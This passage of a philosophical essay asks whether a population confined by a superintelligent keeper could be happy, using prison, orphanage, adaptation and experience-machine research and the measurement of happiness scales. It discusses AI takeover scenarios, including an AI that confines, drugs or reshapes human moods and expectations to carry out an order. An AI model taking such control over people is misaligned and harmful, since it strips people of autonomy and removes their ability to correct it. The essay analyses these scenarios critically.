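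Economists have tried to isolate the effect of prison by studying changes in who goes there and for how long. *The Effect of Incarceration on Mortality* (Norris, Pecenco and Weaver, 2024) followed people in Ohio around the time of their release and found that their risk of death was about half as high while they were in prison. Deaths from murder, overdose and natural causes all fell, and the risk after release was no higher than it would otherwise have been. In Sweden, reforms in 1993 and 1999 made prisoners serve two-thirds of their sentences instead of half. *The Health Effects of Prison* (Hjalmarsson and Lindquist) found that the extra time reduced their risk of death after release, and that the reduction in suicide persisted.

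*Prison, Mental Health, and Family Spillovers* (Bhuller, Khoury and Løken, 2023) used Norwegian health records from 2006 to 2014. A conventional comparison suggested that prison made defendants 12.6% more likely to visit a professional about their mental health. But when the economists compared people before and after sentencing, using differences in the dates of their court decisions, they found that such visits became 19.5% less likely from one to five years afterwards. A separate method, based on the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, also showed a large fall.

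Emergency visits for mental health also fell, which suggests that the overall drop in visits didn't happen just because former prisoners had stopped asking for help. The economists attribute much of the improvement to humane conditions and rehabilitation. Norway spent about $118,000 per prisoner in 2013, nearly four times as much as the United States. The improvement was larger for people who began their sentences in more relaxed open prisons. Offenders on probation or community service, who had access to similar programmes, also made fewer visits, so prisoners may have benefited from the programmes rather than from confinement.

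*Epidemiology, Risk Factors, and Prevention of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviour in Prisons* reports that the Nordic region, which includes Norway, has some of the highest prison suicide rates in the world. The Nordic countries imprison relatively few people, and those they imprison may be unusually troubled. A prison can improve their health and still have a higher suicide rate than a prison full of people with fewer problems.

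Harsher systems may harm people. Kang-Brown (2025), in *More evidence that county jail incarceration harms health, raising death rates*, reports a 39% higher risk of death among people who had been incarcerated in the United States. He wrote for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, and comparisons between people who have and haven't been to jail can suffer from the selection problem that misled researchers in Norway. But a crowded American jail is so different from a Norwegian open prison that both findings could be correct.

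Both scenarios would also confine people who were not already in danger. An ordinary person has less to gain than an Ohio defendant from protection against overdoses and murder, and perhaps more to lose. The lockdowns of 2020 were one of the few times governments restricted the movements of whole populations. Jane Pirkis and colleagues (2021) examined suicides in 21 countries during the first months of the pandemic and found no general increase. That is somewhat reassuring, although people were at home with their families and telephones, and expected the restrictions to end.

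A keeper could reduce suicides further by treating depression and removing the means. About 90% of prison suicides are by hanging or self-strangulation, so prisons remove places to attach a rope and watch vulnerable inmates closely. Company may also help, since prisoners in single cells are at higher risk. Mundt and colleagues found lower suicide rates in countries with more crowded prisons, which could be because cellmates intervene, or because poorer countries have crowded prisons and less reliable records. An AI that kept people together and watched them constantly could probably prevent nearly all suicides, even among people who remained very unhappy.

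### Getting used to it

People's moods often partly recover after their circumstances change, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. The standard example is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, who interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people recently paralysed in accidents and 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the paralysed group at 2.96. The paralysed group was less happy than the winners, although popular accounts often claim the two were equally happy. Still, the gap was smaller than many people would expect.

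Brickman and his colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they could not see whether anyone adapted. Richard Lucas (2007) used surveys that had followed people in Germany and Britain for years, before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on how severe the disability was. It recovered little afterwards, so people evidently don't adapt to everything.

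Prisoners seem to adapt somewhat. Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino interviewed new prisoners in Canada repeatedly during the 1980s and found that depression and anxiety were common at first and declined over the following year or so. *Characteristics of persons who died by suicide in prison in France* cites case studies in which a large share of suicides happened in the first week, and several studies that found a higher risk among people awaiting trial. But the first week can also bring drug withdrawal, the shock of arrest and uncertainty about the sentence, so later improvement isn't necessarily adaptation to confinement. Most prisoners also know roughly when they will leave, and may feel better as the date approaches.

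The first generation in a human zoo would probably suffer most at the beginning. Some of their distress would fade, and some might last for life. People born there would not experience the initial loss but, like zoo-born polar bears, they might still suffer from lacking something they had never had.

The clearest evidence comes from Romanian orphanages. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 young children, nearly all of whom had spent most of their lives in institutions, to either foster families or the usual institutional care. Charles Zeanah and colleagues reported in 2009 that by age four and a half, 44% of the children assigned to institutional care had an anxiety or depressive disorder, compared with 22% of those assigned to foster care. Many of the children had not adapted to institutional life, even though they had been fed and sheltered and few could have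 remembered any other life.

The children in Romanian orphanages mainly lacked affection. The orphanages had too few staff, who worked in shifts and each looked after many children. Children in a human zoo might have devoted parents and plenty of friends, in which case the Romanian results would not apply to them. No one has run an experiment in which children grew up with their families in permanent, comfortable confinement. The closest case is perhaps East Germany, where a generation grew up behind a closed border with parents, schools and jobs. But people in most of East Germany could watch West German television, so many of them knew what they were missing.

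## What would count as happiness in a controlled population

If the East German government had managed to jam West German television, its people might have been more content, because they would have had less to compare their lives with. Whether they would also have been happier depends on what happiness is, and philosophers define it in ways that lead to opposite conclusions about the same controlled population.

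### A state of mind and a life that goes well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two senses of the word "happiness", a state of mind and a life that goes well for the person living it. Philosophers usually call the second well-being. The state of mind is a psychological fact about someone, as depression is, while well-being involves a judgement about what is good for people. Suppose Ned is cheerful, but his wife and friends secretly hate him. Someone who found this out would probably still call Ned happy, but would stop saying he was doing well.

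According to the Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025), the philosophers Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron found that most laypeople distinguish "being happy" from "doing well".

"Happiness" can mean a state of mind or a life that goes well, and confusing the two senses produces arguments that are only about words. If one person says the inhabitants of a zoo are happy because they laugh a lot, and another says they can't be because nobody would envy them, both may be right. It is clearer to call the state of mind "happiness" and the life that goes well "well-being".

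### The main accounts

Hedonists identify happiness with a balance of pleasure over pain. Many also think that well-being consists in this balance. *Theories of Well-being* (Crisp, 2016) traces this view back to Plato's *Protagoras*.

Hedonists disagree about how far pleasure must outweigh displeasure for someone to be happy. On the traditional view, any surplus is enough. Some psychologists have claimed that flourishing takes more than three times as much positive feeling as negative, although the evidence for any particular ratio is highly controversial. A zoo inhabitant who enjoys ten of her sixteen waking hours and is sad for the other six has a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. She is happy by the traditional standard but would need more than twelve good hours a day to meet the stricter one.

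Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, objects that hedonists count too many pleasures as part of happiness. Eating a cracker is pleasant, but it doesn't make anyone a happier person. He identifies happiness with a person's overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of being depressed or anxious. Someone in a good emotional condition tends to feel joy more than sadness, has energy and becomes absorbed in what they do, and is at ease in their surroundings. Dispositions matter as well as feelings, and *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (Haybron, 2022) gives examples such as a propensity for a relaxed or cheerful mood. A woman who keeps so busy that she rarely notices her distress, but bursts into tears whenever the house goes quiet, could have mostly pleasant days without being happy in this sense.

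Others identify happiness with life satisfaction, a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole. This view respects people's own priorities. An artist who suffers for her work may affirm her life while feeling terrible, and a life-satisfaction theorist can still call her happy. But satisfaction also depends on what people consider a good enough life, and their values may not settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical country whose people are satisfied with anything better than agony, and another whose people have more of what they care about but are dissatisfied because they expect more still. The people in the second country could be better off, even by their own priorities. A keeper could therefore raise life satisfaction by persuading people to expect less, without improving anything.

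The provisional definition of happiness as feeling good and judging one's life to be good combines these accounts. It leaves little out, but it is unclear whether someone who meets only one of the two conditions counts as happy.

Two further accounts concern only well-being. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want, so a novelist who wants readers and wrongly believes she has them is worse off than she thinks. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whatever they feel or want. Their lists often include friendship, knowledge and achievement. Aristotelians, the best-known members of this group, emphasise virtue and the full use of human capacities, so they would not say that a contented couch potato is living well.

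### Four people under a keeper

A hypothetical woman in the zookeeper scenario, the lamenter, has good food, good health and close friends. She enjoys most of her day, but underneath she grieves at being kept and wants to leave. In the happiness factory, a drugged man experiences a career as a celebrated polar explorer through virtual reality. In the 1984 scenario, a contented citizen likes her job and her family, and has never heard of superintelligence or of a government that people could vote out. Her neighbour, the dissenter, hates the system and has told nobody.

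The table lists a verdict on each of them. The rows for pleasure, emotional condition and life satisfaction are about whether the person is happy, and those for desires and objective goods are about whether their life is going well.

| Account | Lamenter | Drugged man | Contented citizen | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure over pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Emotional condition | No | Depends on the drug | Yes | No |
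| Life satisfaction | No | Only if he can still judge his life | Yes | Possibly |
| Fulfilled desires | No | Mostly not | Mostly | No |
| Objective goods | Some | Very few | Some | Some |

Hedonists add up the lamenter's hours and find more good than bad. Haybron would look at her underlying condition and find that she is not at ease where she lives. These different standards affect how to read Tegmark's two descriptions of the zoo. People "lament their fate" in one and do so only "occasionally" in the other. That difference matters a great deal to a hedonist but less to a life-satisfaction theorist, because someone who seldom thinks about her captivity can still conclude, whenever she does, that it has ruined her life.

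The drugged man is a harder case for Haybron. A drug might only give him pleasant sensations, or it might change his moods so thoroughly that he would respond cheerfully to anything. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) lists fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. If happiness is an emotional condition, a keeper with that much control could apparently make the man really happy. Life satisfaction takes more than a good mood, because he has to be able to step back and form a view of his life, which a permanently intoxicated person may be unable to do.

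He has also never been to the Antarctic. If he wanted to explore it, his desire is unfulfilled, even if the snow around him is a convincing imitation, but if he only wanted the feeling of exploring, he has what he wants. A keeper that could edit motivation might make him want only the feeling. A desire theorist would then have to explain what was wrong with his life or accept that nothing was wrong with it.

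The contented citizen is happy on every account of happiness, so she is the best case for the 1984 scenario. She may still not get everything she wants. For example, she may want to teach her children the true history of their country, but fail every evening without noticing because the state has falsified the records. An objective-list theorist would say that love and useful work make her life better, and that her ignorance makes it somewhat worse.

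The dissenter lives in fear, so Haybron would hardly call her at ease. But like the suffering artist, she may affirm her life, because she has kept her own mind in a place designed to prevent it. She has knowledge and courage that her neighbour lacks, although secrecy must spoil many of her friendships. An Aristotelian might judge that she is living better than the contented citizen, while a hedonist would say the reverse, even if they agreed about everything both women have felt.

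### The fox and the widows

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that have narrowed to fit a person's options. He was criticising utilitarians, who judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. If the fox no longer wants grapes, a utilitarian has no reason to give it any, yet the fox stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them.

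Elster did not object to people deciding, after long thought, to stop wanting what is out of reach, as a Stoic or a Buddhist may. The fox's preference instead changes without the fox noticing, to relieve the discomfort of frustration. One sign of this is that the preference would change back if somebody lowered the vine, whereas someone who had tried grapes and disliked them would still dislike them.

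The economist Amartya Sen argued that the very poor, exploited labourers and wives under their husbands' control often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because permanent grief would make life unbearable. Measuring only their pleasure or their wants would therefore underestimate how badly off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Women there generally got less food and medical care than men, so Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier. The survey asked about health, not happiness, but if people can stop noticing their own illness, they can presumably stop noticing other deprivations.

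Both examples fit the first generation in a human zoo better than the later ones. The fox had seen the grapes, and people who remembered freedom and gradually stopped wanting it would likewise have adapted in Elster's sense. The lamenter's grief shows that she hasn't. The contented citizen never developed a wish for an open society, so she had none to give up. Sen's argument applies to her more easily than Elster's, because it depends on how deprived people are and not on how their wishes formed. But a critic would still have to show that she is deprived, even though she has enough to eat, good health and people who love her.

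Almost everyone's preferences have adapted to their circumstances. Few adults still want to be astronauts, and most people do not dwell on not living to 300. A critic of the zookeeper scenario therefore needs a way to distinguish sensible acceptance from the worrying kind.

### Informed and autonomous

In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner argues that well-being is authentic happiness. To be authentic, happiness must be informed, so that people are responding to the life they really have. It must also be autonomous, so that the response is their own and not the product of manipulation or of values absorbed uncritically from an oppressor.

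Sumner describes a woman who is happy for years with a partner who, unknown to her, is unfaithful and uses her. During those years she says her life is going well, but after she finds out, she may call them a cruel hoax. Her later judgement has more authority because she knows more. She might instead decide that the years were good regardless, and Sumner would accept that judgement too. His test is whether the missing information would have changed her own response, and nobody else can decide how much she should care about the truth.

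The happiness factory fails this test badly. Tegmark's AI produces the drugged man's cheerfulness directly, and if he takes the virtual expedition for a real one, he is also misinformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about soma, Huxley's drug, which guarantees happiness whatever happens. The case of ordinary antidepressants is less clear. They might weaken the connection between people's feelings and their lives, or they might restore it if depression was preventing someone from being themselves. Before treating the lamenter, a doctor in the zoo would have to decide whether her sadness came from illness or from understanding her situation.

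To apply Sumner's test to the contented citizen, someone would have to tell her everything and see if she was still content. She might be, since plenty of people know that others have more political freedom and do not much mind. The state's refusal to let her find out suggests that her rulers are not confident she would stay content. Her autonomy is doubtful too. All children get their first values from other people, so a state education alone can't show that she lacks autonomy, but in her country anyone who openly examines those values disappears.

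Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, also includes authentic happiness in well-being, but for a different reason. He thinks well-being consists in fulfilling one's own nature, and that a person's emotional condition is an important part of the self. On this view, a keeper that altered people until they liked the zoo would have to explain whether it was fulfilling their original natures or the ones it had given them.

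Many philosophers find such tests disrespectful because they let an outsider overrule a person's own report that she is happy. People have often used this kind of argument against women in poor countries, and against religious believers everywhere. In a 2002 essay, the philosopher Uma Narayan discussed the Pirzada women of Delhi, who lived in seclusion and wore the veil outside their homes. They complained about the restrictions and saw what they lost by them, but they also valued the standing that seclusion gave them and knew the consequences of defiance. Narayan described them as bargaining with their circumstances. They were not dupes, and an outsider who dismissed their preferences would have understood their lives less well than they did.

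The philosopher Serene Khader tried to answer this objection without giving up the idea of adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she accepts that deprived people usually reason well, so she does not define their preferences as failures of autonomy. For her, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. A mother who goes hungry so that her sons can eat may be making a sensible choice among terrible options. An aid worker should try to improve those options, ask the mother what she wants, and be prepared to find that the suspicion was mistaken.

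This reply works well for aid workers, who can leave and whom nobody has to obey, but less well in a zoo. Khader's approach depends on people speaking freely in conversation, and the keeper controls everything the inhabitants might gain or lose by what they say. If conditions never improve, nobody can discover whether the inhabitants' preferences would have changed. Her definition also relies on some agreement about what basic flourishing is, so it contains a short objective list of goods, and a strict hedonist would reject it for that reason.

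### The experience machine

The happiness factory closely resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, scientists have built a machine that can give people any experiences they like. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time, then comes out briefly to choose the next two. In a 1989 version, friendly, trustworthy aliens provide the machines, and people enter for life and forget doing so.

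Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He thought they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of doing and being those things. He was arguing against any theory on which only how life feels from the inside can be good or bad for someone, the most famous being hedonism.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Life in the machine would feel better than ordinary life, yet most people turn it down. The best explanation is supposedly that they value contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation of that is supposed to be that such contact is good for them. Both steps can be challenged, because people might refuse for some other reason, and even a large majority can value something that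 does them no good.

Most people do refuse to enter the machine. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), gave Nozick's original story to 79 students in New Zealand, and 66 chose reality. But he judged that about a third of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the story. For instance, they worried that the machine would break down or thought of people who depended on them, although Nozick had said to ignore such problems.

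In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retold the scenario, a man tells someone that, because of a mix-up, their whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether they would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to three groups of 24 American students. He told one group that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, told another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and told the third nothing about their real lives.

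Weijers later tried to remove other distractions. In one version, he asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, so that neither option was a complete change. He ran further tests online and described them in a set of workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018).

| Situation | Share preferring the machine |
|---|---|
| Outside, deciding whether to enter (Weijers, students) | 16% |
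| Inside, with a prison cell waiting in reality (De Brigard) | 88% |
| Inside, told nothing about reality (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Inside, with a fortune and Monaco waiting in reality (De Brigard) | 50% |
| A stranger who has spent half his life inside (Weijers) | 55% |
| Outside, deciding whether to enter (Weijers, online) | 42% |
| Outside, after family and friends have entered machines of their own (Weijers, online) | 68% |

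People usually quote De Brigard's prison result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the few students in that group who chose reality with the large majority who refuse to enter the machine, but does not mention the prison. Someone who prefers a pleasant illusion to a cell may still value reality a good deal. The Monaco result is more impressive because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious.

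De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. When he told another group that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith (2011) asked a similar question of a more varied sample from two countries, and 71% stayed. But Smith pointed out that people who leave the machine lose everyone they have ever known. Wanting to keep one's family isn't obviously a bias, even if the family is simulated. Weijers's online results support Smith, since many more people would enter the machine once reality no longer contained their friends.

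The size of the status quo bias is uncertain. Weijers raised the share in favour of the machine from 16% to 55% in three stages. Cleaning up Nozick's story added about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and having the stranger spend half his life inside added another 12. Only the last change directly concerns the status quo. De Brigard's groups were very small, and he did not test Nozick's story on the same students, so any comparison between his scenarios and Nozick's is rough.

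Other philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and the other inside the machine. When Richard Rowland (2017) tested this, more than 90% of participants said that a stranger should choose the real life. But he did not let them answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. A hedonist forced to choose might also pick the real life, because someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters loses nothing by choosing reality and gains a little if the theory is wrong.

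Drugs seem to bother people less than illusions do. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would accept an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that made them feel just as good. The pill changes how people feel about the world without hiding it from them. This suggests people would resist Tegmark's AI less if it still gave them drugs but no virtual reality.

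In a 2011 version of his test, Weijers told participants that people inside the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60% thought the stranger should connect. In the later version, the stranger only felt as if he made decisions, and 55% thought he should connect. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance. These students apparently did not think real choice was worth giving up much pleasure for, at least in somebody else's life.

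These results suggest caution about what people say of the zoo. Readers who recoil from the happiness factory may partly be recoiling from change. If a keeper opened the gates and nobody left, that would also be poor evidence that life inside was good, since half of De Brigard's students said they wouldn't leave a simulated life for a real one in Monaco. The results don't prove hedonism, and Weijers concluded only that his fairest version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence either way.

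The factory also differs from Nozick's machine in ways that should worry even someone who would gladly enter the machine. Nozick's customers volunteer, choose their own experiences and can trust the staff. Tegmark's AI confines people because that is the most efficient way to carry out an order. Distrust of the operator is therefore a sensible reason to refuse the factory, though Nozick's thought experiment rules that reason out.

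*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds the example of virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users meet one another there. A factory that put people in a shared virtual world could give them real friends, conversations and reputations, and an objective-list theorist would object to it much less than to one that kept each person alone with simulated companions.

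### False utopia

A population could be content with its keeper and still have suffered a disaster. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom warns that designers need to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it. The outcome might seem desirable to people now but really be a "false utopia", in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost".

Bostrom does not say what the essential things are. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, suggests freedom, autonomy and self-expression, and illustrates the danger with a well-meaning AI that decides the best thing for humanity is to put everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. Eden inserts the word "temporarily" when quoting Bostrom, so that people judge the false utopia desirable only for a time. This changes the idea slightly, because Bostrom's sentence is about a judgement people make now, before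 the event. It does not imply that the inhabitants will ever see their mistake, and if the keeper controls their moods, they probably won't.

A utopia in which everybody feels wonderful can be false only if something other than feelings matters. A hedonist would have to call it a real utopia. Hedonists can still make sense of warnings about false utopias, because the designers might be wrong about what people enjoy. The designers could abolish struggle and discover too late that most of people's pleasure came from it. Tegmark's benevolent dictator, whose subjects find their lives pleasant but meaningless, may have made this kind of mistake.

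Philosophers have argued about well-being since Plato without settling it, so a keeper that irreversibly built its zoo around one account would risk everyone's future on that account being right. If it chose hedonism and hedonism is false, the inhabitants would lose most of what makes life worth living and be in no condition to object. If it chose an objective list, it might make people miserable for the sake of goods that aren't really good. Either error would be much less serious if the arrangement were reversible, because people could leave or change the rules.

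As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests that people who are unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate what they would think of it if they were more intelligent and had a very long time to deliberate. This resembles Sumner's requirement that happiness be informed, except that the test comes before anyone enters the zoo. The result would depend heavily on whose values the AI started from. If it started from the contented citizen's, it might conclude that she would still approve of the only world she has known.

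### Accounts that allow a happy zoo

Every account of happiness as a state of mind allows that people kept in a zoo could be happy. Under hedonism and Haybron's theory of happiness, captivity matters only if it affects how people feel or are disposed to feel. Evidence from prisons, orphanages and nursing homes is therefore relevant, but a clever enough keeper might solve every problem these places have had. Life satisfaction is even easier to provide, because people's expectations can fall to match whatever is available.

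Control might even help people be happy. Haybron's "contextualism" is the view that people tend to do best when their social and physical surroundings guide or limit their choices. A country with a healthy food culture, for example, may do more for people's diets than individual willpower does. But nobody is in charge of a food culture, and it changes as people cook different things. A keeper could provide similar benefits, but the arrangement would lack ordinary cultures' ability to correct themselves.

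Desire theorists would judge each inhabitant separately. The lamenter can't be doing well while her strongest wish is to leave. If her grandchildren want only what the enclosure contains, their lives would go well on the simplest version of the theory. Some desire theorists count only the desires people would have if fully informed, which makes the grandchildren's case as uncertain as the contented citizen's.

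An objective list rules out a good life in the zoo by definition only if it includes something no zoo can provide and treats it as indispensable. The obvious candidate is a say in the rules. But on most lists, each good adds to well-being and none is required. Someone with friends, knowledge and worthwhile achievements is doing fairly well even without political power; otherwise hardly anyone in history could have lived a good life. Aristotle was stricter, since he thought human beings are political by nature, but even he might have been partly satisfied if the inhabitants ran their own affairs inside the zoo. Freedom might also be worth having when it doesn't make anyone's life go better, but that is a separate question from what well-being is.

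Under Sumner's theory, people in the happiness factory as Tegmark describes it would not be authentically happy. People in the 1984 scenario very probably would not be either, because the state has erased the evidence they would need to judge their lives. Some people in a zoo could be, because autonomy in Sumner's sense concerns how people come by their values, and captives can still form their own. A woman who knew that she was a captive, had thought about it without pressure and liked her life anyway would be authentically happy. Her keeper would have to tell the truth and tolerate criticism, and would risk finding that many other captives had thought about it just as carefully and wanted to leave.

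Defining happiness to include freedom would settle the matter. People in every zoo would then count as unhappy, even if they sincerely felt cheerful. But "safe but unhappy" would no longer describe what it would be like to live there. Critics who think that these cheerful people have lost something could make a stronger case by naming the loss.

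## How the happiness of a controlled population could be measured

Even if philosophers agreed on what happiness is, researchers would still have to find out whether a controlled population was happy. This is difficult even in a free country, where few people have much reason to lie to a researcher.

### Ratings, moods and bodies

Most happiness research relies on a single question. In the best-known version, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril introduced in 1965, people imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10. The bottom step is the worst possible life for them and the top step is the best. They then say which step they are on. A researcher who uses the ladder assumes that people can sum up their lives in a few seconds and will answer honestly. Comparing two populations also requires people in both to mean the same thing by each step.

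In mood sampling, a phone buzzes at random moments during the day and its owner reports how they feel right then, without having to sum up their life. Matthew Killingsworth collected 1.7 million such reports from about 33,000 working Americans for a 2021 study of income and mood. The method suits hedonists better than life-satisfaction theorists. The lamenter in the zoo, who enjoys most of her day, could score high on mood sampling and low on the ladder.

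People's later judgements of an experience can also differ from how it felt at the time. In a 2003 trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman had doctors leave the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes in half the cases, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. The patients given the extra minutes endured more discomfort in total, yet remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. A keeper could presumably raise its ratings in a similar way by making sure that bad days ended well.

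Stress hormones and brain activity seem more promising for a frightened population, because people can't easily fake them. But *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) points out that these measures depend on the ratings they might replace. Scientists can only identify a brain signal as a sign of happiness by comparing it with how happy people say they are. If the ratings are wrong, the signal will probably be wrong too. A signal that works in ordinary volunteers may also fail in the happiness factory, where a drug could produce the signal without the feeling.

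Kaiser and Oswald tested whether ratings predict behaviour. They used surveys that had followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years, and looked at "get-me-out-of-here" actions, such as leaving a job, a home or a partner. They also included hospital visits, although a doctor or relative may make that decision. People who gave lower ratings one year were more likely to take these actions the next. For example, Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting.

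In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted people's actions better than a set of facts about them, including their income, education and marital status. The margin was often small. For Germans moving home, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other facts explained 8.9%. For British workers changing jobs, the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%.

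This is good evidence that the ratings measure something real, at least in rich democracies. In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser said he did not know whether the results would hold in low- and middle-income countries. The study also tested people's ratings of particular parts of their lives, not of life as a whole. In a zoo with several kinds of housing, a researcher could check whether people who disliked their quarters moved to different ones. But the keeper doesn't let anyone leave the zoo, so the researcher couldn't use the same test to check whether people who said they liked the zoo really did.

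### What the steps on a scale are worth

Suppose researchers ask people in a free society and in a zoo to rate their lives from 1 to 3. In the free society, half the people answer 1 and half answer 3. In the zoo, everyone answers 2. The average answer is 2 in both places, but the two populations are equally happy on average only if the difference in happiness between 1 and 2 is as large as the difference between 2 and 3.

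| Happiness that answers 1, 2 and 3 stand for | Free society's average | Zoo's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 and 6 units | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 4 and 6 units | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 2 and 6 units | 3 | 2 |

The same answers are therefore consistent with either population being happier. Doubts like this are old, and the Happier Lives Institute describes how economists effectively gave up measuring feelings and studied preferences instead, before interest in happiness revived in the 1970s.

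Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that the problem is worse than unequal steps. Fabian et al. (2024) find two arguments in that paper: that answers give only an order, as in the table above, and that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy, because each answer covers a range of feelings.

If researchers know nothing else about those feelings, they can be certain that the zoo has the higher average only if nobody in the zoo gives the lowest of three answers, nobody outside gives the highest, and the share of people in the zoo who give the highest answer is at least as large as the share of people outside who give the middle one. Without the last condition, the people in the zoo who give the middle answer might be barely above the bottom of the range it covers, while those outside who give it are near the top. In its empirical appendix,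 *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018) found no pair of groups that met these conditions.

Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang showed that this settles which group is happier only if both curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose happiness *h* has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Someone who thinks the differences between very happy people are larger than the scale suggests could replace *h* with *e*^(*ch*), where a higher *c* stretches the top of the scale more. The new average is exp(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2), which depends on the spread as well as the mean. Two groups change places when

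*c* = 2(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²).

For example, suppose the zoo has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the free society has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The zoo is happier on the original scale, but the free society overtakes it once *c* exceeds about 0.27. That is fairly mild stretching, since by Bond and Lang's comparison *c* would have to be about 1.29 before happiness in the free society was as unequal as American incomes. If the zoo's mean were lower, stretching the bottom of the scale could put it ahead, because more people in the free society are very unhappy.

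This matters particularly for a controlled population because a keeper that fed, housed and entertained everyone in much the same way would probably make people's happiness more uniform. The spread of happiness would then differ between the two populations, and whether the zoo was happier could depend on whether great joy is further from ordinary life than great misery is.

Bond and Lang used transformations of this kind to reverse nine well-known findings. One is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans did not report becoming happier as their country grew richer. The spread of happiness narrowed as incomes rose, so stretching the bottom of the scale can turn the trend into an increase. They needed a *c* of about 0.68 in that direction to remove the paradox, and 1.87 to make the increase even weakly significant.

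One answer to Bond and Lang is that some ways of stretching a scale are more believable than others. *A Happy Probability*, an Oxford working paper, argues that researchers should ask how close a scale's steps are to equal instead of requiring them to be exactly equal. To estimate this, Kaiser and Lepinteur (*Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, 2025, revised 2026) asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then drag markers along a line to show how far apart they had understood the numbers to be. The markers started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer.

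Kaiser and Lepinteur measured unevenness with an index that is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. The index is the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value. After excluding inattentive participants and correcting for people who didn't make the effort to move the markers, they found an average of 0.17. Other methods mostly gave lower figures. One compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height and gave 0.14.

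On a scale with three answers, the index is the difference between the two steps, each measured as a share of the whole scale. The uneven scales in the table above both score 0.33, about twice the participants' average. But even slight unevenness would separate the free society from the zoo, because they tie when the steps are equal. If 60% of the free society answered 3 and 40% answered 1, the zoo could come out ahead only if the index exceeded 0.2. If 70% answered 3 and the rest answered 1, it would have to exceed 0.4. So the scale might change which population comes out ahead when the difference between them is modest, but probably not when it is large.

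Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being and tested whether they could reverse the direction of each by stretching the answer scale, so that the steps between answers were no longer equal. They could reverse about 60% if they allowed any stretching, but only about 25% if they stretched the scale no more than their participants' answers suggested was plausible. Those 25% included almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers emphasised. Comparisons between the sizes of effects, such as how much extra income would make up for losing a job, were much less reliable than the directions. Surveys might therefore show that captives were less happy than free people without showing how much extra comfort would make up for their captivity.

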